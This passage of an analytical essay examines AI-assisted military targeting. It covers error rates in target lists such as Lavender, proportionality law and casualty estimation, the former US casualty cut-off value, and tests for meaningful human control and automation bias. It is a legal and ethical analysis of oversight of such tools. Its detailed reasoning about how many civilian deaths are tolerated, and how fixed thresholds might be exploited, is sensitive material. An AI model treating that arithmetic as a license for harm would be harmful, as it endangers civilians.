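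The analysis appeared in March, before CNN's sources said that officials had bypassed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. If the same people who dismissed an alert about this record also approved the strike, recklessness becomes easier to prove. But an alert that a record is old does not warn that the building is a school. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible when several organisations are involved. The committee that reviewed the bombing advised against charging either the aircrew, who had received the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency.

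Knowing the error rate changes the argument that civilian deaths were a mistake. An officer who honestly believes that one man is a fighter can be mistaken about him, but a commander who approves attacks on 1,000 people, knowing that 10 percent are civilians, can't claim surprise when about 100 civilians die. At the same error rate, even a list of 100 names has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing no civilians, if the errors are independent. The commander has therefore foreseen the mistakes, though without knowing who the victims will be.

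Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, this knowledge is strong evidence of recklessness because it shows that the commander knew the risk. The parties would still dispute whether taking that risk was justified, which again depends on whether staff could have made further checks. Under the Rome Statute, a person also intends a result if he knows that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that the deaths of some wrongly listed civilians fit that description. The defence would answer that officers directed each attack at someone they believed was probably a fighter, and that expecting errors is different from directing attacks at civilians. Both arguments are plausible, and no international court appears to have decided a case about such a list.

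Testing a tool before using it to choose whom to kill is a feasible precaution, so commanders are not safer if they never measure its error rate. A commander who avoids the test because of what it might reveal already suspects a problem. One who measures the rate and then adds checks for the doubtful names has a much better defence than one who measures it and then removes checks.

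## How is proportionality judged when the target may be the wrong person?

Staff who have made every feasible check may still be only 90 percent sure that a man is a fighter. If his family and neighbours would die with him, the commander must also apply the rule of proportionality, which limits harm to bystanders. The rule's wording assumes that the target is lawful, so it does not directly address the one-in-ten chance that he is a civilian.

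### The rule, term by term

Under Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on attacks not to launch one that fails this test. As customary law, the rule also binds the United States, Israel and Iran. Chatham House (2018) calls its essence uncontroversial. The difficulty is deciding which harms and advantages count and how to compare them.

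The treaty's drafters chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, write that the official who reported on the drafting could not explain the difference, but they think the chosen words require more certainty. Lawyers also disagree about whether to count indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power after a strike. The American manual leaves out remote harm because it is hard to predict, while Schmitt and Schauss would count indirect harm if it is foreseeable.

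The words "concrete and direct" limit the military advantage an attacker may weigh against civilian harm. The ICRC's commentary says the advantage should be substantial and relatively close, and that attackers should disregard gains that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. The British manual likewise excludes "some pious hope" of a better military situation one day. A death counts as an advantage only for its military effect. Schmitt and Schauss explain that the advantage of killing a commander might be the disruption of his unit, which would be small if a capable deputy took over the next morning.

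"Excessive" harm has no agreed measure. Gisel's report of a 2016 expert meeting, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, quotes an Israeli military manual that says there is no set formula and calls proportionality "a question of degree". The ICRC's commentary says civilians' interests should prevail where there is reason to hesitate. A war-crimes conviction under the Rome Statute requires more: the harm must be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall advantage, and the attacker must have known it would be.

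Commanders judge each attack in advance, using the information reasonably available to them. A strike that kills 40 civilians can therefore be lawful if the commander reasonably expected two deaths, and a strike expected to kill 40 can be unlawful even if nobody dies. The definition of a single attack is less clear. Under the American manual, commanders consider the advantage of "the attack as a whole", which could include several coordinated strikes.

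### How staff estimate who will die

To estimate collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property, staff first choose a weapon and an aim point. They then map the area that blast and fragments could reach, identify the civilian buildings inside it, and estimate how many people will be there at the time of the strike. If nobody has watched the buildings, staff may use typical occupancy figures for the area.

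Suppose a bomb would destroy houses with 500 square metres of floor space, and staff assume three people per 100 square metres at night, so they estimate 15 deaths. A smaller bomb or a different hour might lower the estimate. But if displaced relatives have doubled the number of residents, the same bomb would kill 30.

The figures behind such estimates can be poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census data. He also said that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon compare its predicted civilian deaths with the actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally not practical to isolate how far one tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis, the CNA researcher, disagreed and said that predicted and actual outcomes do differ. The spokesman's point about isolating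 a tool's effect is fair, but checking a prediction is much easier than proving that a tool saved lives, because it requires only the estimate and a competent investigation after the strike.

An estimate can also be wrong because it omits something. On 17 March 2017, the United States dropped a bomb on two snipers in a building in West Mosul, Iraq. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had placed there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

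### The American cut-off value

For about 17 years, American commanders also worked with a casualty threshold, which the Pentagon came to call the non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

The idea came from a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. Peter Gersten, then a major running the cell that controlled Predator drones, told Defense Daily that a drone had found Omar getting into his car. A military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but the general in charge held fire and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance, so that lawyers could not stop a strike that fell within them. Gersten imagined the general approving a strike with four possible civilians present because the limit, or NCV, was six.

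The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Under President Obama it was zero for most targets until commanders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017), the limit also varied by region for political reasons, and was zero in Afghanistan, where civilian deaths damaged relations with the government, but higher in Iraq and Syria.

A commander who expected to exceed the limit had to ask for permission. Gersten said he had sometimes woken the head of Central Command, Lloyd Austin, to request a limit of 15, and that Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Gersten saw this as proper trust in a trained officer. In his experience, then, asking for approval never stopped a strike, although having to ask may have discouraged weaker requests.

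The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. Critics of American strikes disagreed about whether this was a loss. Garlasco thought a limit was little use if nobody could trust the estimates staff compared with it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought a limit forced officers to discuss which casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the limit was lower. That is plausible, though commanders who set a low limit probably take more care in other ways too.

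Garlasco said in 2021 that broader work on reducing civilian harm, including training, casualty tracking and investigations, had replaced the cut-off. The Pentagon has since cut back this work too, as a Department of War report (2026) confirms, though some commands kept part of their staff.

### Fifteen bystanders and a 90 percent chance

Suppose a commander is 90 percent sure that a man is a fighter and expects a strike on his house to kill him and 15 bystanders. If the military advantage of killing a fighter is *V*, the expected advantage of the strike is 0.9*V*, a tenth less than if the commander were certain. Expected civilian deaths rise only from 15 to 15.1, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the man is also a civilian.

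The expected number of civilian deaths per unit of military advantage is about 12 percent higher than it would be if the target were certain to be a fighter. Almost all of that increase comes from the lower expected advantage. If the commander would accept at most 16 civilian deaths when the target is certain to be a fighter, the equivalent limit at 90 percent certainty is 14.4, and the strike no longer meets the commander's standard for proportionality.

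About 1,500 bystanders die in 100 such strikes, along with 90 fighters and ten men wrongly on the list. The ten mistaken strikes kill about 160 of these people for no military gain. The table shows what two improvements would achieve.

| | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strikes, 15 bystanders each | 90 | 1,510 |
| The ten mistaken strikes called off | 90 | 1,350 |
| All 100 strikes, but five bystanders each | 90 | 510 |
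| Both improvements | 90 | 450 |

In 100 strikes with a 10 percent error rate and 15 expected bystander deaths each, perfect identification would save 160 civilians by preventing the ten mistaken strikes. Lowering the expected bystander deaths to five per strike would save 1,000. The casualty threshold can therefore matter much more than the error rate, although Lavender's 10 percent error rate attracted more attention than the 15 or 20 civilian deaths that officers could reportedly accept for a junior militant. The threshold is a maximum, so average deaths may be well below it. A force that lowered it might also have to give up some strikes if it could not find a smaller bomb or a better time. If commanders accept no bystander deaths and their estimates are right, the only civilians killed in the 100 strikes are the ten people the force misidentified.

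The law is less clear on how to treat the 10 percent chance that the man is a civilian. If he is, he is a wrongly chosen target rather than a bystander, and the other 15 people die in an attack that had no lawful objective. Staff who work through the rules in order might decide that 90 percent certainty is enough to call him a fighter, and then weigh the 15 deaths against the full advantage of killing a fighter, without reducing that advantage to account for the doubt.

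To assess whether to attack an uncertain target, Schmitt and Schauss multiply the value of the effect the attacker wants by the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the attack kills the target, and the chance that his death has the desired effect. They weigh the result against the harm of attacking the wrong person, multiplied by its probability. In an invented example where the three chances are 90, 80 and 50 percent, the expected advantage is 36 percent of its full value. Doubt about whether the death would have the desired effect lowers the advantage more here than doubt about who the man is. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formulas mechanically, because the value of an effect cannot be measured exactly.

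Legal experts also disagree about whether to multiply harm by its probability. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed that harm need not be certain to count as expected, but that a mere possibility is not enough. A minority thought that less likely harm should weigh less. The majority held that attackers must count harm in full if they expect it and may ignore it if they do not. If officers applied the majority's view to misidentification, they might ignore a 10 percent chance of killing the wrong person in each strike, although about ten such deaths would be predictable over 100 strikes.

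### Lives and military advantage have no common unit

The arithmetic doesn't show whether 15 deaths are excessive, because nobody can state *V* in civilian lives. Some delegates raised this objection when states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, fearing that attackers could override any protection for civilians by claiming a large enough advantage. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor later described the comparison as one between "unlike quantities and values".

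People can still judge clear cases. Killing 100 civilians to kill one sentry is excessive on any reasonable view, and one expected civilian death probably isn't excessive if the attack stops a missile aimed at a crowded city. Most disputes concern the cases in between, which two commanders acting in good faith may judge differently.

Numbers can also help without a common unit for civilian lives and military advantage. If two plans offer the same advantage and one would kill fewer civilians, the commander should choose that plan. If a force accepted five civilian deaths for a junior fighter last week and accepts 20 today, it should be able to explain what changed. A 10 percent chance of having the wrong man lowers the expected advantage by a tenth, whatever the value of *V*. But arithmetic can't determine the point at which harm becomes excessive.

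### Fixed numbers and the reasonable commander

The law leaves proportionality to the judgment of a "reasonable military commander", a trained and competent officer who assesses in good faith the information available at the time. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) worries that decision-support systems will leave this officer with little to judge, and argues that the trend began before AI, with cut-off values that set an acceptable number of deaths before anyone knows the circumstances of the strike. Software can then estimate the deaths, compare them with that number and present the result as a reason to attack.

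One risk she describes is anchoring, in which the first figure people see influences their later judgment too much. If a program estimates four civilian deaths and an analyst then reports that a wedding party has arrived next door, an anchored commander might raise the estimate only to 10 when 40 would be realistic. Another risk is that commanders who repeatedly accept software's recommendations lose the skill to make the assessment themselves.

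Software can also make an estimate look more exact than it is. In the 500-square-metre example, the figure of 15 depended on an assumed density. If the real number could be anywhere from five to 40, a commander who sees only "15" on the screen would conclude that it is below the threshold of 20. Showing the range would reveal a substantial chance of exceeding the threshold.

Dorsey gives a strong account of how the legal test could turn into a comparison of two numbers. Her evidence that this has made proportionality decisions worse is weaker, because she cites no experiment comparing commanders' proportionality judgments with and without such software. Unaided judgment also has problems. Gisel reports that some commentators expect commanders to apply the rule very differently from one another, and a vague standard is easy to stretch under pressure.

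Like Dorsey, Gersten criticises the cut-off because he thinks it intrudes on a commander's judgment. But he wants commanders to be free to act quickly in confused situations, while she wants them to think harder about civilians. Removing the cut-off would satisfy both, but it would not settle how much harm a commander should accept.

Taylor Woodcock, whose research the Asser Institute (2023) summarises, concludes that decision-support systems cannot currently make the contextual value judgments that proportionality requires. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, an article on artillery in the US Army, is more favourable to the tools. It argues that commanders who use AI still have a duty of good faith, but that fulfilling it now requires them to understand how the system works and how it processes information. Both positions can hold if software supplies facts and people decide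 what harm is excessive. That division is hard to maintain in practice, because choosing which harms to count is already partly a value judgment.

### A proportionality score in software

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) tried to simulate a human planner assessing proportionality with an AI system. In their hypothetical operation, a cyberattack disables an enemy's air-defence computers in a coastal city for 60 minutes. The attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

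The model tracks six quantities over a one-hour planning period: the planner's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the planner's trust, the planner's workload and the authority given to the AI. For example, it calculates the change in the AI's authority as:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

The simulation starts with trust at 0.40, shared understanding at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority at first rises at a rate of 0.18. Trust later collapses, the AI loses authority, and the military advantage falls below zero. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 percent of the planning period. Maathuis and Cools treat this as a legal failure that requires the planners to delay, change or abandon the attack.

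The simulation shows how trust and workload might interact, but it is a poor test of proportionality. Maathuis and Cools chose the inputs for a hypothetical case and didn't compare the score with decisions by commanders or lawyers. They treat the AI's loss of authority under high uncertainty as a strength of the model, but the formula subtracts uncertainty, so more of it lowers the AI's authority, other things being equal.

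The legal reasoning is also doubtful. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, but the value of disabling air defences depends on what the attacker can then do. A planner's loss of trust in a program might be a reason to doubt its estimates, but it doesn't make the air defences less important. Proportionality legally depends on what the commander expects when deciding on the attack, so the share of an hour in which a score was positive has no legal meaning. Maathuis and Cools suggest adding a calculation that treats collateral damage as a range of possible outcomes. This would improve the model, although someone would still have to decide how much harm is excessive.

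### What happens when lawful targets are plentiful

Strikes can add up to enormous harm even when each one is judged perfectly. Shany and Shereshevsky note in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* that the law permits attacks on enemy fighters but doesn't generally require them. They describe the law as a ceiling on harm and the harm that armies actually do as a floor. The gap exists because soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of compassion, governments hope for reconciliation, or an army can't find every target.

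In that 2025 essay, Shany and Shereshevsky mainly opposed autonomous weapons programmed to attack every lawful target they find. They thought these objections generally did not apply to decision-support systems, because a person can still decline to attack. In his 2026 essay, Shereshevsky draws on further joint work with Shany to argue that decision-support systems threaten restraint in another way, by removing the shortage of targets.

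He gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike were expected to kill two bystanders and a reasonable commander could accept that, attacking every target would kill 36,500 bystanders a year instead of 200. Every strike could pass the proportionality test, because the test compares the harm and the advantage of one attack. Officers could still refuse any strike, but they would have to choose restraint far more often, because a lack of intelligence about targets would no longer limit them as it had before.

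Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems, or would attack as widely as their staff could manage.

Applying the existing proportionality rule strictly would prevent some of this harm. As a force works down its list from commanders to cooks and part-time guards, the concrete advantage of each strike should fall, and so should the number of bystander deaths the attacker can accept. An attacker might argue that the advantage lies in destroying the whole organisation, to which each death contributes. But an attacker who counts the advantage of the whole campaign should presumably also count all the bystanders the campaign kills.

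### A legal limit on civilian deaths

Shany and Shereshevsky consider several remedies, including a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. One version would presume a strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. In the example of 15 bystanders, a threshold of five would require the attacker to justify each strike by more than the target's membership in an armed group.

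Shereshevsky acknowledges that a high-value target would be hard to define. He also warns that the defending side might exploit the rule by placing more of its fighters and equipment among civilians. If everyone knew the threshold was five, an armed group could house each commander with six civilians. David Deptula, the retired general, similarly objects to banning all attacks that are certain to kill civilians. He says such a ban would let fighters create a legal sanctuary by surrounding themselves with civilians.

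The existing rule already gives defenders some incentive to keep civilians near targets, because an attack becomes harder to justify as more civilians are present. Publishing a number would make the rule easier to exploit, because defenders would know exactly how many civilians are enough. A presumption against attacks above that number is less vulnerable than an absolute ban, since an attacker could still overcome it for a very important target. But attackers would be tempted to call many targets very important.

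The rule would also apply only to strikes that used the software, so investigators would have to know which ones did. The US military could not say for certain whether the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was one of them. If nearly every strike passes through a platform such as Maven, it would be simpler to apply the limit to all strikes.

Dorsey's concern about fixed numbers applies to this proposal too. Officers might treat four deaths as acceptable for any target because the legal threshold was five, even though the ordinary proportionality test would still apply below it. Gersten's imagined general reasons this way, counting four people against a limit of six and going ahead.

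## What makes human control meaningful?

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough information, time, understanding and authority for a decision to use force to be truly theirs. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of each is enough. A general who approves a strike because four expected deaths are below a limit of six has made the decision himself, but anyone applying the same limit would also have approved it.

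### From a campaign phrase to a set of conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for controls on weapons. The British government had promised that weapon systems would always be under human control. But in a 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Article 36 objected that someone always sets some limits before launching an autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little.

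The group set three requirements for each attack. Operators and planners need adequate information, including the reason for suggesting each target. A person has to take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The paper was about autonomous weapons, but decision-support systems can also fail to meet its information requirement. B., the officer who checked Lavender's targets, took a positive action each time, but his superiors didn't require him to find out why the program had marked anyone. Article 36 (2015) later stressed that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

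Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, compared such definitions with the way armed forces already fight. Another campaign group had demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. They replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a rock can't be stopped once it is thrown. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to act and depend entirely on sensors. They still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot understands the weapon and uses the information to make a judgement, whereas someone who just presses a button to fire whenever a light bulb goes on does not have it.

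"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer" (2015) concludes that, for human control to be meaningful, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and operators must be trained to control it effectively.

The pilot's case suggests that a few seconds can be enough when little remains to check, but someone reviewing a name on a list of suspected militants may still have almost everything to check. Horowitz and Scharre also accept that people rely on others' decisions, as long as this is not blind trust, because each person remains responsible for their own part. That works if a lawyer or an analyst took the earlier step, but if a program took it, some person still has to answer for its output.

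### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to say who is responsible for what an autonomous system does. They started from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The first condition can fail, for example, when someone with agoraphobia sees good reasons to go out and help a stranger but is unable to act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same theory to people and machines that reach a decision together.

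Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole process to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. For example, the system should report children at the target if they are there and not otherwise. They describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The Minab strike seems to have failed this condition. The database still labelled the building as military after it became a school, so the label no longer depended on what the building was. An officer who relied on the label could not respond to the presence of children, however much the officer cared about them.

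The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. A commander who allows reviewers 20 seconds per name is in a similar position, because the commander created the conditions in which they cannot judge.

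Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when no one has bad intentions. Programmers may know a system's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. The reports about Minab suggest a similar gap between the staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence and Palantir, which said this was not its responsibility.

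On this theory, an attack can be under human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. Israeli commanders who knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's selections were wrong, and ordered strikes anyway, may therefore have had more control than B. did. The objection to their conduct would be that they chose badly, which more control would not have corrected.

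### The Red Cross and American positions

The ICRC applied the idea to decision-support systems in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. It accepts that such tools can help to protect civilians, but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. It calls someone who attacks solely on the basis of a program's output a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC wants users to compare the output with all other reasonably available information, and developers to build screens that let users challenge it. It also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing parts of the process to leave time for thought.

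The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains that no single level suits every weapon and situation. For example, a ship's gun may have to fire at an incoming missile faster than a person could aim it. The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations could control every part of it and still exercise almost no judgment. Conversely, software that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground removes control from the pilot but does what the pilot wants.

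According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American diplomats rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Both sides agree that pressing a button by reflex is not enough, but they disagree about whether international rules should set a minimum for everyone. The American position rightly allows for differences between weapons, and it requires testing, training and clear displays. But an officer can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether 20 seconds is too short.

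### Five tests for an approver

The positions above are too general for an inspector to judge whether one officer's approvals amounted to meaningful control. They do suggest four more specific conditions, and a fifth shows whether those four have any effect.

| Condition | What would show that it holds |
|---|---|
| Independent information | The approver consulted a source that the tool did not use |
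| Enough time | The time per target covers the checks that the target needs |
| Knowledge of how the tool fails | The approver can describe its common errors and find them in old cases |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Refusing is about as easy as approving and does not damage a career |
| Refusals that occur | The approver refuses some targets, and wrong ones more often than right ones |

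Suppose an officer receives 60 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift, and six are wrong. Reviewing all 60 takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, or 20 hours at 20 minutes each. At the slower pace, the officer could finish 24 during the shift and would have to leave the other 36 to colleagues or another day. The numbers of refusals in this table are invented.

| Review of all 60 targets | Total reviewing time | Wrong targets refused | Wrong targets approved |
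|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each, using the tool's summary | 20 minutes | 0 | 6 |
| 20 minutes each, using only the tool's evidence | 20 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 20 minutes each, with an independent source | 20 hours | 4 | 2 |

In 20 seconds, an officer can read a name and a score, and perhaps listen to a voice. Even an officer who knows that the tool confuses men who share a phone has no time to check whether a particular target shares his, and so may have full authority to refuse targets but no basis for deciding which ones to refuse.

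With 20 minutes, the officer can open the file and notice a contradiction or a bad translation. But mistakes like the one about the baker stay hidden if all the evidence comes from the tool, so the extra time helps much more if the officer can consult an independent source.

Twenty minutes is only an example. Assessing a radar station transmitting a known military signal might take much less time, and assessing a man asleep among his relatives might take hours.

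The short review also leaves seven hours and 40 minutes of the shift free. If the officer had no other duties, he could have spent eight minutes on each target. B.'s checks probably took less than an hour a day in total. He may have had other work, but the number of names alone doesn't explain why each check was so short.

Even a small penalty for refusing targets can influence an officer's decisions. If approving takes one click but each refusal requires a 30-minute written explanation, refusing all six wrong targets would take the officer three hours. A careful officer might then approve a doubtful target.

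The number of targets an officer refuses proves little by itself, but it is more informative when the officer refuses none. If each target independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, only about one in 560 batches of 60 targets will contain no errors, so an officer who approves all 60 has almost certainly approved at least one wrong target.

The tests also help to separate an officer's failings from those of the people who designed the job. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, people don't consult evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, which they associate with giving up one's own judgement, people know of contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the Lavender officers had no reasonable time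 to verify targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the tool, not automation bias. An officer who had 20 minutes to check a target but didn't open the file would instead fit the weak form.

### When the approver absorbs the blame

An approval that fails all five tests can still identify a person for investigators to hold responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

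Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in an important tank, and a related instrument was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

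Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. Research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly, but a failed handover doesn't count as a fault in the autopilot, so only the pilots can be at fault.

The 60 approvals could produce the same result. The log would show who approved each target, but might not show who set the pace, chose the cut-off or decided that approvers would see only a summary. According to the American paper, personnel remain responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever the weapon. This prevents them from blaming the machine, but doesn't give them the means to make a better decision.

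Operators do not always become crumple zones. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known about the software fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Minab doesn't clearly fit the pattern either, because the Pentagon has not publicly identified the person who approved the strike. The risk of creating a crumple zone is still a good reason to use the five tests when assigning blame. If an approver had no time or independent evidence, investigators should look first at whoever designed the review.

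### Control before the final approval

Some writers think the final approval gets too much attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures properly, even if nobody intervenes at the moment of attack. Asaro and O'Connell disagree and want a person to make a decision close in time to each attack.

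Earlier decisions, such as where to set the cut-off, can do more to determine who might die than months of individual approvals. In the invented city of a million people, lowering the cut-off from eight to seven, which may have taken a minute, added 9,790 names, most of them civilians. An approver who handled 60 names a day would need about 163 days to review them all.

But planners can't know everything that will happen after they finish. A family may return to a house, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can be exercised from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures guarantee it. A general would have to understand the software's weaknesses, the likely presence of civilians, the training of the operators and the chance of enemy interference, among other things. A procedure can require this understanding without ensuring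 the general has it.

The most convincing answer is to spread control across design, command and use. Developers would have to establish how the tool fails and show users how old its data are. Commanders would be accountable for the cut-off, the casualty threshold and the time allowed for review. Approvers would judge whether each target is still lawful. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* similarly divides the human role into strategic, operational and tactical levels. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls testing in realistic conditions essential to making human control meaningful.

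When control is spread across several stages, everyone may assume someone else has checked, as military planners did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Each stage therefore needs a named person who knows what people at the other stages have and have not done. Good testing by the developer can't make up for an approver who never looks at the target, because the developer has never seen it.

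### Is the term too vague for law?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They proposed conditions for it, but their research centre told diplomats that it took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it (CNAS, 2015). The United States objects that people interpret "human control" differently and that detailed standards could quickly become obsolete.

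A legal term can be vague and still be usable. The law of armed conflict already relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which nobody can define with a number. But decades of manuals and court cases have clarified those words somewhat, and far fewer exist for "meaningful human control". Governments could all accept the phrase without changing what they do.

Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* tries to make the standard more precise with a test based on time, geography and discernment. Limits on time and area make sense for a weapon that searches for targets after launch. They are less useful for a program that produces a list of targets, because the danger comes from how people use the list. Article 36 now wants separate rules for systems that recommend targets, including a ban on using them as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. That rule would also be hard to apply,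 since an officer could say he relied mainly on his own judgement of the tool's evidence. The five tests would be easier to enforce because most concern facts that investigators can find in logs.

### What if the machine is more accurate?

A human check can make results worse. Suppose a tool sorts 2,000 vehicles, half of them military and half civilian, and is right 97 percent of the time for both kinds. A person doing the same job is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the tool's.

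| Who decides | Civilian vehicles attacked | Military vehicles missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The person, who can overrule the tool either way | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The person, who can only refuse the tool's targets | 3 | 127 | 130 |

If the person's opinion always prevails, the human check more than triples the number of errors. The crew of the USS Vincennes caused this kind of harm. If the person can only refuse targets, fewer civilians die, even though total errors more than double. This is possible because "accuracy" counts both strikes on civilians and missed targets as errors, though they harm very different people. The person would prevent fewer deaths if they tended to make the same mistakes as the tool, and some of the 97 extra missed targets might later kill people.

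The argument for letting a machine act without a person's approval is strongest in defence against incoming missiles, where an operator's refusal can lead to deaths and there is little doubt about what the target is. CNA (2018) recommends that diplomats concentrate on outcomes instead of processes such as human control. The American paper also argues that using a technology that protects civilians better is likely to be more ethical than refusing to use it. This is a serious objection to requiring a person's approval everywhere. But an armed force that relies on it would have to show that the tool is more accurate in actual use, which is hard when people disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group.

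Greater accuracy would also not settle every decision. No measurement can show that a program is right about how many bystanders' deaths are excessive, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. The advocacy group Article 36 argued in 2013 that the law depends on people who are free to break it and choose to comply. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also treat accountability and moral agency as purposes of human control, separate from catching errors. A force could agree with these arguments and still let software identify vehicles, while people decide which kinds of target to attack and how much harm to accept.

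Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people tend to feel the weight of killing, and that empathy can restrain them. People also feel anger and grief, which is why B. trusted the software more than a bereaved soldier. Empathy requires some knowledge of the person who may die. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a voice is male learns almost nothing about the man or his family, so this argument does not support such an approval, however accurate the list is.

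## Which rules require a human decision, and what do they leave out?

No treaty specifically requires a person to approve an attack that software has recommended. The law of armed conflict applies whatever tools an attacker uses, but most of the newer rules on military AI concern weapons that can attack without human approval. Those rules usually don't cover an armed force that has an officer approve each name on a list, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each.

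### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires "appropriate" human judgment over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, a standard that American diplomats also defend. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Pentagon can field a weapon that selects its own targets if the weapon passes realistic tests and senior officials approve it before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

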